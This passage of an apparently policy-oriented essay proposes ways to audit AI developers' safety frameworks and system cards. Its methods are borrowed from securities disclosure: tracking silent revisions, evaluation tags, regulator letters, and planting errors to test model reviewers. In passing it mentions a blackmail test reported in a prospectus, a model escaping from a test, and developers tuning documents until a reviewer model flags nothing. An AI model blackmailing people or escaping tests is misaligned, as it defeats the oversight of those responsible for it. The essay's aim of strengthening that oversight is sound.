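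The comparison has to follow individual commitments, as Zhu (2026) does in *Silent Revision*. Zhu collected every available version of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu classed each commitment as kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved to another document or newly added. A change counted as material if it altered the commitment's scope, its threshold, who had to act, how binding it was, what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a result.

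Zhu then read the developer's own account of each revision, such as a changelog or blog post, and asked whether someone who read only that would learn of the change:

silent revision rate = (material changes the account does not identify) / (all material changes)

Developers had published some account of the revisions for eight of the twelve pairs, and those eight contained 392 material changes. The accounts left out 118 of them entirely (30 percent). For another 134 (34 percent), they mentioned the commitment or its general type but not what had changed or in which direction. On a strict reading, which counts both groups, the silent revision rate was 64 percent.

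One of the changes removed a figure from Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The old version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, while the new one referred only to "historical rates". Yet DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. A similarity score for the whole text would change very little if only that figure were removed. It would pick up Anthropic's extensive rewrite for version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but would not show which of the 86 material changes mattered.

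Zhu also reports that 75 percent of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. The share falls to just under half of all material changes when 173 new commitments are included. In their accounts, developers failed to identify 70 percent of weakened commitments, compared with 52 percent of strengthened ones, though Zhu draws no conclusion about motives.

The 30 percent figure is more reliable than the 64 percent figure. A Claude model did the first round of coding and Zhu settled the doubtful cases, but no other person coded the changes independently. Two other Claude models largely agreed with Zhu on which changes were material. They agreed much less on whether an account had fully or only partly announced a change, and the 64 percent figure depends on that distinction.

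SB 53 requires a justification for each material modification, and the EU code requires a changelog, but neither requires a list of every altered commitment. Zhu proposes requiring one that states the direction of each change. A redline, a copy with every edit marked, would also meet the requirement. Anthropic publishes redlines for most revisions, but did not for version 3.0. A developer could comply with a redline rule and still bury one important edit among hundreds of trivial ones.

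Reviewers should save their own copies of developers' documents. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced without a new version number, and two of the replacements made material changes.

System cards are harder to compare because each one describes a new model. Reviewers could borrow the method Choi and colleagues used on calls with investors by listing the tests in a developer's previous card and asking why any are missing from the new one.

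### Boilerplate and specificity

The boilerplate score doesn't carry over to AI developers' documents because it requires a large set of documents. A phrase that appears in three-quarters of 7,000 filings is almost certainly standard wording, but one that appears in eight of ten frameworks may just be a term from the statute, such as "catastrophic risk".

A specificity score can be calculated for a single document, but almost any system card would score higher than it deserves. "The model answered 61.3% of 212 questions correctly in June 2026" is full of figures, yet a reader can't tell from it what test score would have stopped the release.

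The idea behind the scores is still useful. Here are two invented commitments:

"We regularly assess our models for dangerous cyber capabilities and take appropriate measures."

"Before each release we run 40 simulated intrusions. If a model completes 20 or more, we do not release it until an outside assessor has approved its safeguards."

An investigator could prove that a developer had broken the second promise, but could hardly prove that it had broken the first. Reviewers can check by hand whether a breach of each commitment could be proved, since the earlier versions that Zhu traced contained between 17 and 73 commitments each. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria and found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether the developer had kept them.

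Such ratings would also give developers public credit for precise promises, which SB 53 otherwise discourages.

### Tags for a transparency report

XBRL tags work because accounting rules already define most of the items, and because the tags save people from copying figures from thousands of filings by hand. No comparable rules define most of the items in AI developers' documents, and there are so few documents that tags would save little reading. The main benefit of tags would be to make each developer either fill in a field or leave it visibly blank.

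Researchers have already built much of the format. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) offers a shared record for AI test results that covers who ran the test, on which model, with what settings, and how to interpret the score. Such details can matter a great deal. Testers published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for an older model, LLaMA 65B, on the same benchmark because they used different software.

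A minimal set for a transparency report could have six tags. Here they are for an invented model, Tern 3:

| Tag | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Tern 3, fixed version of October 14, 2026 |
| Evaluation | Simulated network intrusions, 40 tasks, five attempts at each |
| Threshold | Stronger safeguards required at 50% of tasks (framework version 2.1) |
| Result | 18 of 40 tasks, or 45% |
| Date | October 2–6, 2026 |
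| Evaluator | The developer's own staff |

A reviewer can get several questions from these six lines. The developer ran the tests a week before the released version's date, so it may have tested a different version. The threshold comes from version 2.1 of the framework, and if version 2.0 had set it at 40 percent, the model would have crossed that earlier threshold. If the 40 tasks are a sample of the intrusions the model might attempt, the 95 percent interval runs from about 31 to 60 percent, which includes the threshold, so the true rate may exceed it.

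The date of a test should be required. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) lists the fields of the *Every Eval Ever* record, in which the evaluator's relationship to the model is required but the test date is optional.

The model tag may be the hardest to get right. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. All nine gave their models dated or numbered versions, but none published enough for an outsider to confirm that customers were using the same model that had been safety-tested. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" while it replaced the model behind it. A company can also change a model's behaviour by altering its instructions or safety filters, without changing the model. The tag therefore needs an identifier for the whole system, which the developer updates whenever it changes any part.

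Tags carry over as a way for reviewers to find gaps and ask questions. They can't show that the 45 percent figure is true, or that the testers tried hard enough to bring out what the model can do.

### Letters that rivals can read

Comment letters work because SEC staff can question any company, the company has good reason to answer, and its rivals can read the exchange. Brown, Tian and Tucker found that companies revised their risk factor disclosures after the SEC questioned an industry leader. Their evidence comes from a large market, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the number of companies, and AI developers probably watch one another more closely than most companies do.

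SB 53 doesn't set up a routine exchange of this kind. OpenAI answered the Midas Project's complaint through reporters and never had to say whether it had assigned the missing tiers. A regulator could have asked in an official letter which tier GPT-6 Astra received for loss of control, who decided, and when.

An agency could write to a developer after every major release, and publish the letters and replies with sensitive details removed. A letter about an unfixed security flaw would have to stay confidential for longer. Developers might do what many companies do, and agree to change a sentence just to end the questions. Even so, this is among the cheapest techniques to adopt, and one of the few that can reveal facts that aren't in the documents.

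### Checking claims with a language model

A language model can compare each claim in a system card with the developer's framework and quote the passages that conflict, whether there are 60 documents or 60,000. It doesn't need a training set of false system cards to do this, so if it does it well, the shortage of known cases matters much less than it does for a classifier.

*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how the company's models should behave. A language model split the text into 405 rules, grouped the related ones, and looked for situations in which no response could satisfy two rules at once. For each conflict, it had to describe a concrete situation and show that nothing else in the document resolved it.

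It reported 13 conflicts, and the researchers confirmed five of them. That precision of 38 percent is fine for a list that a person will check, and each genuine conflict cost about $11 to find. In one, a user asks the model to add comments to broken code and return only the code. One rule requires the model to leave everything else unchanged, and another requires it to produce code that runs. OpenAI responded positively when the researchers reported the five conflicts.

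Claims that are nearly right are harder to catch. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models could tell when a cited passage didn't support a legal statement. The models almost always noticed a citation to the wrong case, but when the citation was to the wrong passage of the right case, they caught only 37 to 61 percent of the hardest examples in court opinions. They often missed these errors because they accepted a passage on the same topic as support. A system card that cites the right test but overstates the result would pose the same difficulty.

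A model can therefore check documents against one another even when there are few of them. But even a better model couldn't tell from the documents alone whether a developer ran a test or left out a worse result.

### Measuring errors without known cases

An agency that relies on a language model needs to know how often the model is wrong, and it can't wait for enough real falsehoods to be discovered. It can instead plant errors in genuine documents and count how many the model finds.

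Researchers have developed this method on scientific papers. In *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), the best model found 39 percent of the planted errors when it could name ten suspect passages. Newer models have done much better on other tests. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers. The best systems found 71 percent of the errors in astrophysics papers and 81 percent in machine learning papers.

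Their design would suit AI documents. They planted errors at three levels of severity, from a small change in a decimal to percentages that added up to more than 100. They put only a few errors in each copy to keep it realistic, and left one copy of each paper unaltered to measure false alarms. They also chose papers published after the models' training data ended.

Given the same one-sentence instruction, one leading model found 61 percent of the astrophysics errors and another found 12 percent. Detailed instructions raised the weaker model's share to 37 percent. An agency therefore has to test the exact model and instructions it plans to use, and test them again after every update.

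Suppose the agency plants ten errors in each of 20 new system cards, spreading each card's errors over several copies. If the model finds 140 of the 200, its catch rate is 70 percent, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points (somewhat more if errors in the same card tend to be equally hard to find). This estimate is far more precise than one based on three real cases a year.

Some of the planted errors should be deletions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that none found were all deletions. In a transparency report, a missing result may be more serious than a wrong one. The framework and the law do list much of what a report should contain, so reviewers can ask the model about each item by name.

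Tests that use planted errors probably overstate how well a model detects deception. An editor who plants an error changes one passage and leaves the rest of the document alone, so the error often contradicts something nearby. A developer who wanted to hide a bad result would make the whole document consistent with the lie. A high score on planted errors therefore shows that a model can catch mistakes and careless falsehoods, but not that it can catch careful deception.

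An agency can also have experts check what the model flags. In *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025), experts checked 316 possible mistakes that a GPT-5 system had found in 60 published AI papers and judged 263 of them genuine, a precision of 83 percent. The system found only 60 percent of 90 errors planted in other papers, so a tool can be right about most of what it flags and still miss many errors.

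To estimate how many errors the model misses in real documents, experts would have to read passages it did not flag. If they read 100 chosen at random and found no errors, the true error rate in unflagged passages could still be as high as about 3 percent. Among 3,000 unflagged passages, that would be about 90 missed errors.

Alternatively, an expert and the model could review the same documents separately, and the agency could estimate the total from how much their findings overlap:

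estimated total = (errors found by the expert × errors found by the model) / errors found by both

If the expert finds 24 errors, the model finds 30, and 18 errors appear in both sets, the estimated total is 24 × 30 / 18, or 40. Together they found 36, so about four remain. The formula assumes that an error one of them misses is no harder for the other to find. Omissions are probably harder for both to find, in which case more than four errors would remain.

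### Expect developers to adapt

Public companies apparently cut back on negative words that appeared on word lists once programs began counting them. AI developers could adapt much faster because they are few and technically skilled, and some build the models a reviewer would use. A developer could run its draft through the same model and revise it until the model flagged nothing.

Reviewers should therefore use models from several developers and avoid relying on a developer's own model to judge its documents. Refusals can be a problem as well as bias. Xie and colleagues found that commercial models often refused to analyze the Model Spec in depth until the researchers replaced the names of OpenAI and its models with invented ones.

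Facts that someone else controls are harder for a developer to game. An outside evaluator can publish its own results, customers can record which version they were using, and the victim of an attack can report it, as Hugging Face did.

### Proposals modeled on securities law

Some researchers want to build AI disclosure into securities law. In a policy brief for the Social Science Research Council, Strauss and colleagues propose a new 8-K item for AI incidents, modeled on the 2023 item for cyberattacks. A company would report a failure that had a material effect on its business, such as a model that mispriced loans or the sudden loss of an outside model that a product depended on. The proposal would also add a permanent section to the 10-K, with machine-readable tags, on how the company manages AI.

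In *Is the SEC Ready for the AI IPO Era?*, Jia traces the SEC's cybersecurity rule from staff guidance in 2011 through a Commission statement in 2018 to the final rule in 2023, and recommends the same gradual approach for AI. Jia leaves open whether guidance would arrive before the first AI developer's S-1. Anthropic's S-1 became public before the SEC had adopted its advisory committee's proposal.

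These filings also cover only companies that have to report to the SEC, so a developer could avoid the new 8-K item by staying private. In 2012, Congress raised the number of shareholders at which a private company must start reporting from 500 to 2,000, and an investment vehicle that pools many people's money can count as a single shareholder. Strauss and colleagues would count the people behind such vehicles and limit how much a company can raise privately before it has to report.

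Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups, drafted *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026) to explain how companies can cover AI under existing reporting standards. The draft would add no new requirements. Its four parts cover governance, strategy, the management of risks and impacts, and metrics and targets. It distinguishes financial materiality, which concerns what investors need to know, from impact materiality, which concerns effects on people, society and the environment. European sustainability standards already use both.

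*Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities* (2025), from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, examined the formal reports of 50 large companies. Some mentioned that they published system cards, but none of the reports included the cards' findings. A rule requiring developers to summarize those findings in their 10-Ks would be a modest way to close this gap. With such a rule, investors could have read the results of the blackmail test in Anthropic's S-1.

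The main objection to using securities law is that investor materiality leaves out much of the harm to other people. In every example of an AI incident that Strauss and colleagues give, the company's own business is damaged. A model that escaped from a test and was caught before it cost anyone money might never appear in an 8-K, although safety researchers would want to know about it. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) suggest that developers report such near misses to government, to independent experts, and to other developers that share their own information in return.

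Chakravorti's second prospectus, the Public Risk Statement, would directly address harm to others, including harm far short of a catastrophe under SB 53. But a voluntary statement with no penalty for false claims could easily become advertising.

Adding liability could produce the opposite problem, because fear of lawsuits helped fill risk factors with standard warnings. Chakravorti reports that Anthropic already tells investors its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". But Nelson and Pritchard found that companies facing a high risk of lawsuits wrote more informative risk factors while disclosure was voluntary.

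Lawmakers could reduce the danger by treating facts and forecasts differently. A developer should be liable if it misstates a test result, date or evaluator, since it can check all three before it publishes. It should have more protection for an honest estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, because nobody can check that estimate. A developer that feared a lawsuit would probably replace the number with a paragraph of warnings.
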